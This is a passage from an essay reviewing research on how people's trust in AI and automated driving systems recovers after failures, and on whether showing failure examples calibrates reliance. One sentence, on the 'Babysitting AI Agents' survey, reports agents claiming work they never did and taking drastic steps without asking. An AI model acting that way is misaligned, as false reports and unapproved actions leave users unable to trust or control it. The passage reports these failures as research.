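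The experiment can't show what announcing an update achieves if the AI doesn't improve. The AI got much better in every group right after the message, and people did not rate their trust again until they had seen ten more answers. Some of those who read about the update said they regained trust only because the AI also did better. Pareek and colleagues also had that group wait six seconds before the third phase to make the update seem real, a small difference from the other groups. They report the messages' effect on trust ratings but not on how often people accepted the AI's answers.

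Still, the results show why performance alone may be slow to restore trust. People judged the AI on unfamiliar pictures by how it did on familiar ones. They were more likely to accept its name for a strange animal if it had just recognised a common one. The owner of the car is in a similar position. At noon she can see pedestrians as well as the car can, but glare from a low sun may blind her too, so she may not notice every miss or every good stop. She has to infer how the car does at dusk from how it does at noon, and for this car that inference is wrong.

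### Apologies and explanations from cars

The evidence from cars is less encouraging. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2024) found in *To Err is Automation* that an apology, explanation and promise did not restore trust in an automated driving system after it failed. Messages of these kinds had only small effects with robots, and none of them includes news that anyone has changed the car. People may also give words less weight in a car than in a picture quiz, because the next failure could injure them.

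An explanation can even lower trust in a car that drives well. *What Did My Car Say?* reports an experiment in which 232 people watched short simulated drives with spoken and written explanations. Each person saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog, in three versions. The explanation was accurate in one version, described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason in another, and got both wrong in the third. The driving was identical in all three and was meant to be safe and lawful.

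Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control. They also lowered ratings of how well the car drove, even though the driving had not changed. These effects were stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous. Pareek and colleagues found the reverse, with a message raising trust in an AI whose performance was the same for everyone.

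The reaction may be reasonable. If a car slows for a cyclist but the explanation given is a traffic light, the car may have misread the scene and done the right thing by luck. The car in these videos had not failed, so the experiment is about explanations in normal driving rather than repair. Still, it suggests a risk in explaining a miss too soon. If the manufacturer blames glare and the owner remembers that the crossing was in shadow, she has another reason for doubt. She wants an explanation that evening, but an engineer may need days to find the true cause. Until then, the manufacturer could tell her that it doesn't know yet, which would at least be accurate.

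### Machines that notice their own mistakes

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether it matters who points out a mistake. In Sen and Lee (2026), *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

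All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other two groups, and ratings of Drew's expertise differed by a similar amount. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty, and others decided Drew had made the error in good faith. Sen and Lee describe this as repair, but people rated trustworthiness only at the end and every group received a correction, so Drew's own correction may have restored trust, or the outside corrections may have lowered it further.

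Either way, a carmaker has reason to report a weakness before somebody else does. An owner who first hears about the problem with low sun from a regulator's investigation also learns that the company did not tell her. The comparison with the chatbot Drew is loose, since a wrong fact about spinach endangers nobody and people had spent several minutes getting to like Drew.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied a physical robot that solved puzzles with 54 people. It failed in three of the six puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Its response varied:

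- With no awareness, it carried on as if nothing had happened.
- With partial awareness, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
- With full awareness, it apologised and named the problem. It also corrected misplaced and dropped pieces itself.

People rated the robot higher on trust and intelligence when it showed either level of awareness, particularly after misplaced or dropped pieces. They preferred even a vague admission to silence, though it explained nothing and fixed nothing. The result for partial awareness is more useful for the low-sun miss, because a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian can't report having missed him. But it can detect that the driver has braked hard for no reason its sensors picked up, and it could say, "You braked suddenly. I may have missed something."

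Three failures of the same kind in a row also damaged trust less than three different failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues had expected varied failures to suggest that the whole system was unreliable, and a repeated failure to look like a single fault that people could learn to anticipate. If that holds for cars, an owner whose car fails to detect people only in low sun should lose less trust than one whose car fails at dusk, then in rain, then at a roundabout. If the low-sun failures do share a cause, telling the owner so could help her see the pattern.

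### Why a broken promise can cost more than silence

All of these messages carry a risk that silence does not, because the system may fail again. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) ran an online study of repeated failures in which a robot's words did not match its non-verbal behaviour. Trust fell significantly more when the robot broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues, reviewing this work, add that the drop was also larger than when the robot did not respond to its failure.

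Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the car misses ten pedestrians in 100 in low sun, and the manufacturer promises an update that will cut this to one. The owner is 80% sure that the update works, so she now expects about three misses in 100. At the next crossing in low sun, the car misses somebody. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the update works is now:

(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.29

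After that, she expects about seven misses in 100, more than twice as many as before. An owner who knew about the ten misses in 100 and received no promise would have kept expecting ten, even after another miss. The promise led to a bigger fall in trust because it had first made her expect fewer misses.

In this example, the owner who received the promise still trusts the car slightly more than the one who didn't. A broken promise can leave her worse off than silence only if it damages something besides her estimate of the car, most likely her trust in the company. The first miss looked like a failure of competence, but after the promise she may see the second as a failure of integrity, which an apology is less likely to repair. She will also be slower to believe the company's next announcement, even if it is true.

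Broken promises don't always do worse than apologies or explanations. In the *Three Strikes* experiment, the robot broke its promise with its second mistake and again with its third, yet promises ended up about as effective as the other two. Perhaps an apology also loses its value when the robot repeats the mistake, or perhaps people never took the robot's promises seriously enough to feel let down.

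The wording of a promise can also make a real fix look like a failure. Suppose an update cuts the car's misses in low sun from about ten pedestrians in 100 to one. The chance of at least one miss in the next 200 such crossings is still about 87%, so an owner who was told "this won't happen again" will probably see that promise broken. If the manufacturer had told her the two miss rates instead, a single miss would not contradict what she heard, and she would know that she still has to watch the road when the sun is low.

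## Do failure examples teach people when to trust a system?

A miss rate tells the owner how often her car fails in low sun, but not what such a failure looks like. The manufacturer could also show her a crossing that the car handles at noon and misses at dusk. People who favour showing failures expect her to watch the road more closely at dusk and relax at noon. People who would rather let good performance restore trust expect her to think worse of the car in general. To find out who is right, researchers have to keep three outcomes apart:

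- Understanding is whether she can say where the car fails, or predict what it will do in a scene she hasn't seen.
- Rated trust is what she answers on a questionnaire.
- Reliance on right and wrong outputs is whether she leaves the car in control when it will brake and takes over when it won't.

Failure examples can improve a driver's understanding of a self-driving car without changing her trust in it or her reliance on it. She might learn that the car can miss pedestrians in low sun, yet rate it exactly as before and still read her messages at dusk. To assess her reliance, researchers need to measure both how often she depends on the car when it is wrong and how often she takes over when it is right. If a frightening example makes her take over at every crossing, a researcher who counts only the first kind of error will record a complete success, even though she has stopped using a system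 that rarely fails in ordinary light.

### Finding or building the examples

An engineer who already suspects that the sun is the problem can lower it in a simulator until the car fails to brake. More general methods exist for agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, redraw the screen of a video game so that the agent playing it chooses a different action. The method has four steps:

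1. Run the agent and save each screen with the action it chose. The agent makes a random move a fifth of the time, so that it reaches more varied screens, but those moves stay out of the data. Duplicates come out too, and each action ends up with the same number of screens.
2. Train one neural network, the generator, to redraw a screen so that it resembles those in which the agent picks some other action. A second network judges whether the result looks real and which action goes with it.
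3. Penalise the generator if the new screen looks fake, if it goes with the wrong action, or if redrawing it in reverse does not restore the original. The last penalty keeps the changes small.
4. Give the new screen to the agent and check whether it really does act differently.

In one Pac-Man example, the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. When the screen is redrawn with one ghost removed, the agent takes that path, so it was probably avoiding the ghost. The check in step 4 matters because the redrawn screens changed the agent's action in only 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. An older method changed it in 17% to 28% of cases.

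This method would not necessarily produce failures if applied to a self-driving car. The smallest change that stops the car from braking at a crossing may be removing the pedestrian, in which case the car is right to drive on. A counterfactual failure example has to keep the pedestrian and change something that shouldn't affect whether a good driver brakes, such as the lighting.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) works in the opposite direction, starting from a crash on a simulated motorway and searching for different actions in the last five steps that would have avoided it. Five possible actions per step give 3,125 sequences. The program tries 50 at a time, keeps the best, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for five generations. A sequence must prevent the crash, and the program ranks it higher if it changes few actions, changes them late, and would still work if the other cars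 behaved differently. The search found at least one sequence that prevented the crash in 89% of 247 cases. These sequences are counterfactual explanations rather than failure examples, but an engineer could use the same kind of search to find failures, by starting from a safe drive and varying the surroundings until it ends in a crash.

Selecting existing moments is a simpler option. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal to the agent. An agent of this type estimates the total future reward it will collect after each possible action. A state is critical if the best action's estimate exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. Some invented estimates show how this works for a car:

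| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Speed up | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian the car has detected | 10 | −80 | −80 | 60 |
| Pedestrian the car has not detected | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

The last row shows a problem with using critical states to reveal the low-sun weakness. When the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it responds as if the road were empty, so the miss never appears on the list. The owner would have to notice that the list includes no pedestrians at dusk.

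### Do people learn where the system fails?

Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps, using the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They told some of their 72 participants only that the program wins 95% of the time. The others saw a few supposedly critical positions, which were either all correct or contained one planted error. People trusted the program much less when the error was a wrong move by the paddle than when the set was correct, but their ratings did not fall significantly when a critical position was merely missing. People therefore reacted to a failure they could see but mostly overlooked one they had to infer, which supports showing the owner an actual miss.

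Seeing the wrong move also made people distrust the system beyond the situation in the example. They were more inclined to take over even in a position where the paddle still had plenty of time.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues used two driving programs, one trained for longer than the other. They crashed about equally often (once per 700 and once per 640 time steps), but the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw both programs, either in ten critical states each, in a one-minute drive, or in randomly chosen states, and then said how likely they would be to take over in various situations. Only people who had seen the critical states were clearly more inclined to take over from the less trained program. They also gave it lower trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

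That result is encouraging for carefully chosen examples, but it is weaker support for failure examples, because Huang and colleagues chose the states for their importance and not because the program got them wrong. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from the program in general, so the examples seem to have reassured them.

The redrawn Pac-Man screens also helped people understand the agents. Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards: one chased ghosts that had turned blue and edible, one went for power pills, and one mainly avoided ghosts. After seeing five typical screens per agent, 81 participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. People who saw no counterfactual screens got an average of 0.8 of the three agents right, and people who saw the new method's screens got 1.65.

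But the same people did no better when they had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of calibrated trust, though it is closer to reliance. One reason is that people can know an agent's strategy without knowing how well it works. An aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will also score the most.

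Gajcin and Dusparic found less in their crash experiment. They showed 60 people ten crashes with explanations, then nine new crashes without explanations. All the participants had learned which action to change, but only half had also learned what the car should have done instead.

| | Told what the car should have done | Told only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change in a new crash | 42.6% | 42.2% |
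| Knew how to prevent the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The fuller explanations made no real difference to how well people did on the test, but people who received them reported more confidence in their understanding, which could be worse for a driver than learning nothing. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex, since participants had to follow a chain of actions by several cars. Everyone had seen explanations before taking the test, so both kinds may have helped a little, or neither may have helped.

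A later study suggests that the form of the counterfactual is part of the problem. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactual explanations that gave a single alternative value for a feature of the house, and others saw a range of values. Only people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than people with no explanation, and only they chose to rely on the AI more often. Neither group was better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

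A range may be more useful because it describes a boundary. An owner who is told "the car would have braked if the sun had been 20 degrees above the horizon" doesn't know whether it would brake at 15 degrees, but would know if told "the car brakes reliably when the sun is more than 12 degrees up." (Both figures are invented.) However, Röber and colleagues measured how often people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it when it was right. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so more reliance on the AI was probably an improvement in that task.

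### What happens to rated trust?

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five introductions to the same AI, which estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. For each lesion, the AI gave a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The 418 participants, all in the UK, received a general briefing and then one of the five introductions, before rating their trust in 15 predictions.

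| Introduction | What people saw | Average trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71.2 |
| Limitation disclosure | The same, plus the fact that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo can change the prediction | 73.1 |

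(The averages are estimates from a statistical model, before any adjustment for differences between people.)

Positive and negative examples did not differ in their effect on trust. However, the negative examples were predictions in which the AI had little confidence, not demonstrated errors. An AI that reports low confidence in a difficult case is arguably working well, so we can learn little from this result about how trust changes when people watch an AI make a mistake, or whether showing mistakes would put off a manufacturer's customers.

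The limitation disclosure is more relevant because it described something close to a counterfactual failure example, in which a slightly blurred photo of the same lesion gets a different prediction. People who learned of this weakness trusted the predictions 6.3 points more than people who received little information, and estimated the AI's accuracy 5.9 points higher. Both differences remained after Ventura and colleagues controlled for people's general inclination to trust AI and their familiarity with similar systems, but a difference on a questionnaire about the whole system did not.

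The experiment suggests that people can hear about a weakness before they start without any noticeable loss of trust. It doesn't show that revealing the weakness raised trust. The group that received full disclosure had seen the same kinds of examples without the warning about distorted photos, and its average was only 1.9 points lower, which could easily be chance. Any additional information may have made people more comfortable with an unfamiliar system.

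It is harder to determine whether the extra trust was deserved. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the share of correct predictions its members had seen, but a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group given little information and the group told about the AI's limitations differed significantly in calibration on only three of them.

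The cases people saw affected their trust slightly more than the introduction did. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, which had different mixes of correct and incorrect predictions. The set people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introductions added 5.4%. For the gap between trust and the AI's measured performance, the set explained an average of 30.6% of the variation and the introductions 3.2%. Part of this larger difference is arithmetic, because the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The figures for the ratings themselves are therefore a better guide.

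Participants also did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had to judge the AI from its scores, its map and a short lesson on recognising melanomas. Without this feedback, it is not surprising that their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. A driver has much more to learn from, because she usually finds out within seconds whether the car has braked.

Failures revealed during use can be unsettling even when they are harmless. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each in an automated car. The car announced what it detected and why it acted. On one ride it used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any recognition errors. On the other two it used specific words, and 1 of 22 announcements was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. For example,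 it might call a pedestrian a cyclist or announce that a green traffic light was off. The car drove safely and lawfully on all three rides.

| Ride | Felt safe (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Wanted to take over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague announcements | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, one error | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers in a self-driving car were more anxious when its announcements revealed 12 errors than when vague announcements revealed none. Revealing one error did not make them more anxious than the vague announcements did. They also wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with 12 errors than on the ride with vague announcements, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decision.

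Omeiza and colleagues call the errors inconsequential because they never affected the driving. But the passengers could not know that, and a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists might well make a dangerous mistake on another day, so their anxiety was not clearly an overreaction. It was of little use to them, though, because the errors did not depend on the light or any other condition they could recognise. They learned that the car was fallible, but not when to worry about it.

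### Do people reject the right outputs?

The best-known evidence that counterfactuals reduce overreliance comes from a clinical task. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Each person judged a video alone, saw an AI's assessment with an explanation, and then made a final decision.

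Everyone worked under two conditions. In one, the explanation showed the three measurements that had influenced the AI most (feature importance), such as how far the elbow bent. In the other, it also showed how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score (a counterfactual explanation). Each condition had eight videos, and the AI was wrong about five of them.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. That figure is actually the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136. Their detailed counts reveal two changes that partly cancel out:

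| Change with counterfactual explanations | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right AI outputs rejected | 6 more of 21 | 4 more of 30 | 10 more of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

Acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 46 percentage points, a much larger effect than the headline figure, but rejection of right outputs rose by 20 points. The therapists mostly became more sceptical and hardly any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their rejection rate rose by 31 points for wrong outputs and 29 points for right ones. Laypeople did better, with rises of 56 and 13 points.

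Scepticism paid off because the AI was wrong so often. Suppose the same two changes applied to an AI that is right in a share r of cases. The gain in right decisions per case would be:

0.46 × (1 − r) − 0.20 × r

This is zero when r is about 0.70. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would avoid about five wrong decisions in every 100 cases and make about 18 new ones. Lee and Chew deliberately chose many cases that their AI got wrong, and it performed far better on the full set of videos than in the experiment. People might reject fewer outputs from an AI that is usually right, so the calculation is only a reason not to apply the 21% to a reliable system. The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. A driver who takes over when the car would have braked anyway loses very little, so some extra scepticism in low sun is probably worth having.

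The counterfactual explanations also took longer to use (75 seconds per decision instead of 57). People rated the AI that provided them as less trustworthy, at 45 out of 100 compared with 74, but made better decisions with it. Even with counterfactuals, when the AI was wrong, people's judgments were worse on average than those they had made alone. The study had only 17 participants, so all of these estimates are rough.

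People may need reasons to doubt an AI only at certain moments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies counter-explanations, which give reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. When people saw them only while their trust was high, overreliance during those periods fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Total inappropriate reliance fell by 19% to 36% and final decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate, so people had not just become more sceptical of the AI in general.

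The benefits shrank when counter-explanations appeared every time. In one task, people with high trust who saw them every time did worse than people who saw none, possibly because they had stopped reading them carefully. The benefit from counter-explanations is still the most promising result for reliance, but a counter-explanation concerns the decision at hand, while a driver who was shown a failure example in advance has to remember it later, when she is at the crossing with the sun in her eyes.

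### Reading about failures and living through them

People also seem to judge a failure differently depending on how they know about it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a program's code. They had identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, including reporting work the agent never did and taking drastic steps without asking. Each participant read five short scenarios based on real reports. For each one, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how willing they would be to delegate again.

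In 187 of the 365 ratings, the person had experienced the failure. These people rated the failure 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Their willingness to delegate again was almost 0.9 points higher. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a pattern in research on risky choices, in which people give a risk more weight when they have read about it than when they have learned of it through experience.

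If the same is true of cars, a clip of a car failing to detect a pedestrian could alarm an owner more than a real failure that she caught in time. The survey result has at least two other possible explanations. Everyone in the sample still used AI agents heavily, so it left out people who had given up after a bad failure. People who had experienced a failure also tended to have practical remedies, such as giving clearer instructions or checking the work by hand, while those imagining one were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent could do. A failure is less worrying to someone who knows how to deal with it, and a good failure example could show how.

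The survey also indicates why people might need examples. When asked at the start to describe a time an agent had let them down, only half of the participants recalled a specific failure of this type. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds, but after participants had read the scenarios, each kind was familiar to at least one person from experience. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, yet 13 of the 16 people who rated it found it familiar. Similarly, an owner could have seen her car hesitate in glare several times without connecting those moments until a clip reminded her.

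But people were only saying whether they would delegate in the future, not actually deciding whether to do so. Everyone also read scenarios, so we can't tell how willing they would have been to delegate without reading them.

### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence gives some support to using examples to teach people how a system behaves. But better understanding didn't lead to better decisions in the Pac-Man experiment, and neither did more trust in the clinical one. No experiment here lowered people's trust with a failure before showing them examples, so the owner's situation remains untested.

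A better experiment would proceed as follows:

1. Participants supervise a simulated car at crossings in ordinary light and low sun while they have another task to do. They rate their trust in the car separately for each condition.
2. Everyone experiences the same unannounced miss in low sun and rates the car again, to confirm that trust has fallen.
3. The researchers assign people at random to one of three groups. One group watches crossings that the car handles at noon and misses at dusk. Another watches clips of equal length in which the car always brakes. The third watches nothing.
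4. All participants predict what the car will do in new scenes, including some with glare from another source, such as a wet road.
5. They then supervise the car again in both kinds of light, and return for further sessions after a week and a month.

In low sun, a driver can't tell in advance which pedestrian the car is going to miss. The researchers should therefore record how much she watches the road in each kind of light, as well as when she takes over. Compared with the other groups, people who saw failures might respond in several ways:

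| Result among people who saw failures | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| They watch more in low sun and no more in ordinary light | The examples taught them when to trust the car |
| They watch more in both | The examples made them distrust the car in general |
| They predict the misses correctly but watch no more than before | They understood the weakness without acting on it |
| Their trust recovers faster and they watch less in low sun | The examples excused the failure |

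Such a study would have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose that half of the drivers who saw no clips of failures are watching the road when the car fails to detect somebody, and that seeing the clips raises this to 60%. With one such failure per driver, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several failures per driver would reduce that number, but drivers also learn from each real failure, so the later ones would be weaker evidence of what they had learned from the clips.

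## How many failures to show, which ones and when

Suppose the manufacturer shows the owner ten clips of her car at crossings. If it picks them at random from ordinary driving, there is about a 94% chance that none will contain a miss, and about a 60% chance that none will even be in low sun. She would learn almost nothing about the weakness from such clips. If it instead picks clips in which the car fails, she will see what a miss looks like but may conclude that misses are common.

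### Ten clips, five failures

The Beta model, which tallies good experiences (α) and bad ones (β), shows how far an owner's trust could fall if she treats selected clips as typical of her car. Suppose she starts with α = 9 and β = 1, so her trust is 0.90, and then watches ten clips, five of which show failures. If failures and successes have equal weight, her trust falls to 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70. If each failure she watches counts five times as much as a success, it falls to 0.35. But somebody selected those clips, and the car may fail only once in a thousand trips, so she should not have added the clips to her tallies.

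People react to the share of failures in a demonstration. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid for the chance to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error in ten diagrams, 24 after three and 21 after five. This was reasonable, because the ten diagrams were their main evidence of how well the AI worked. An owner who reacted the same way to clips chosen because they show failures would be misled about how often the AI fails.

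The owner's trust might fall less than the formula implies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people estimate an AI's accuracy after each of ten answers in three different tasks. They worked out each person's starting tallies by asking what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. People's estimates moved in the direction the Beta model predicts, but only about half as far. At that rate, the ten clips would lower the owner's trust to about 0.80. She would also update slowly after good drives, so she would need more of them to regain the lost trust.

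In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants did an exercise in which they looked for faults in the AI's answers and explanations. The exercise's cases were unrepresentative, because the AI was wrong in four of the eight.

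After the exercise, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The drop in switching was clearer among people who saw the AI's errors first (39% to 29%), but the order made no significant difference. The changes in reliance also did not differ significantly from those in the group that did eight ordinary cases instead, so fatigue may explain part of the drop. Across all participants, the average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%. People had underestimated the AI from the start, and showing them cases in which it was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct that.

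### Lower trust at dusk only

The owner's car brakes for 99.9% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 90% in low sun, or about 99.4% overall. A good failure example should lower her estimate for low sun and leave her estimate for ordinary light unchanged or slightly higher. The table shows how her estimates might change if she starts with the correct overall figure and applies it to both conditions.

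| | Ordinary light | Low sun | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the example | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| She learns the condition | 99.9% | 90% | 99.4% |
| She distrusts the car everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the example works perfectly, her overall estimate doesn't change, so a researcher who asked only for that estimate would conclude that the example had taught her nothing.

People don't keep such estimates fully separate without help. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the same AI checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with an accuracy of 30%, 60% and 90%. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. General optimism about AI may explain part of this link but not all of it, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks at random, and the AI's actual accuracy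 in one task also predicted people's starting estimates in the next.

If the same share carried over between kinds of light, an example that lowered the owner's estimate for low sun from 99.4% to 90% would also lower her estimate for ordinary light to about 96%. She would then expect the car to miss about 40 of every 1,000 pedestrians at noon, when it actually misses one. The effect could be larger in a car, because crossings at noon and dusk have more in common than grammar and travel planning do. Distrust can also spread to other systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes earlier work in which one AI's failure affected people's views of other AIs more than one person's failure affected their views of other people.

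Separate estimates would not solve the sampling problem either. If five of ten low-sun clips show misses, the owner may conclude that the car misses half of all pedestrians in low sun, when it misses one in ten. The manufacturer can avoid this by showing nine successes and one miss in low sun. The low-sun tally would then be α = 9 and β = 1, which gives an estimate of 0.90. Representing all of the car's driving in the same way would take about 168 clips for each miss, which is more than anyone would watch.

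### Choosing which failures to teach

A manufacturer that knows of several weaknesses also has to decide which are worth an owner's attention. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for a group of similar cases. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct results.

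Low sun has a coverage of about 84%, because most of the car's misses happen then. Its error ratio is 5 ÷ 45, or 0.11, well below the cut-off of 0.5 (one error in every three cases) that Stringham and colleagues used for exam questions and school mathematics. But they recommend a lower cut-off where errors are dangerous, and a single lesson about low sun would cover most of the car's misses, so it is worth teaching.

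Better systems may have fewer weaknesses that are easy to teach. On the mathematics problems, five groups met the cut-off for GPT-3.5 Turbo and contained 38% of its errors. Only one group did for the stronger GPT-4o, and it contained 11% of the errors. Both models are now old. The same could happen with cars. If an update fixed a car's failures in low sun and left only scattered misses, the owner could not learn from a short set of clips when to watch more closely.

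The clips should also show conditions that the owner will meet but has rarely seen. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) steered a trained agent away from its usual route in a simple grid world and recorded what it did next. Participants watched either ten of these clips, ten ordinary clips, or ten clips containing the moments when the agent was most certain what to do. They then predicted its behaviour from an unfamiliar starting point. The clips from unusual situations helped on one of the two tests. The agent had moved into these situations by itself, so all of them were situations it could reach. Likewise, a simulated crossing should show the sun only at heights and angles that occur on that street.

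### Stating the failure rate

The simplest way to stop an owner from guessing the failure rate is to tell her what it is. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people who looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The AI was right 95% of the time in most cases, but only 20% or 40% of the time in certain kinds of cases, such as two similar woodpeckers. One group saw the AI's accuracy for these kinds of cases whenever one came up. Another used the AI without this information, and a third worked without the AI.

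On reviews and birds, people who used the AI with warnings did significantly better than people working alone, while people who used it without warnings did not do significantly better overall. For woodpeckers, one of the two bird groups with warnings, people who saw the warnings corrected errors that others had accepted. They did not rate their trust in the AI significantly differently from people who saw no warnings. Cabrera and colleagues also report that people who saw warnings relied more on the AI in cases without one. This is encouraging for the owner at noon, although groups of about 25 people may be too small to detect a modest drop in trust.

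People can use a failure rate only if they know what to do about it. The AI was wrong about four in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Those who saw the warning did no better on these reviews than the other groups. A driver who knows that an AI fails when the sun is low has an easier choice, because she can watch the road at those times.

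Telling people an AI's accuracy rates in advance may not be enough to help them use it well. In an experiment in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. Everyone first read a card with the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. People who then used the AI without further training were right 77.2% of the time, no better than the AI alone (79.0%) or people alone (78.5%).

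### Describing the condition as a rule

Mozannar and colleagues gave another group onboarding (training before they started work). In each lesson, people judged a photograph and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the set of similar images that the photograph belonged to, saw how accurate the AI and people were on that set, and received advice on whether to use the AI's answer. They could also look through other images from the set, and at the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

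This group reached 82.6%, compared with 77.2% without onboarding. They also chose the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%. Learning where the AI failed didn't make them use it less, but the lessons also covered images on which it did better than people. Showing people only failures might have a different effect.

A third group saw examples with feedback but no descriptions or accuracy figures. They were right 80.4% of the time, not significantly more often than people without onboarding. The descriptions and accuracy figures may therefore help beyond the examples alone. However, this group's examples were also selected by a different method, and the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two kinds of training.

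The same onboarding had no effect on people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person who knows that the AI will get a question wrong may not know the answer either. They taught 20 people the same rules and asked them only whether they would use the AI. Eighteen became better at predicting where it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But everyone answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

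People also applied the rules where they did not fit. Their predictions got worse in four subjects, and on moral scenarios their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. An owner who learns the rule "watch more closely in low sun" could make the same kind of mistake. She might start to distrust the car under bright street lamps, which may not affect it, and ignore the possible risk from glare off a wet road.

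### Pairing a failure with a close success

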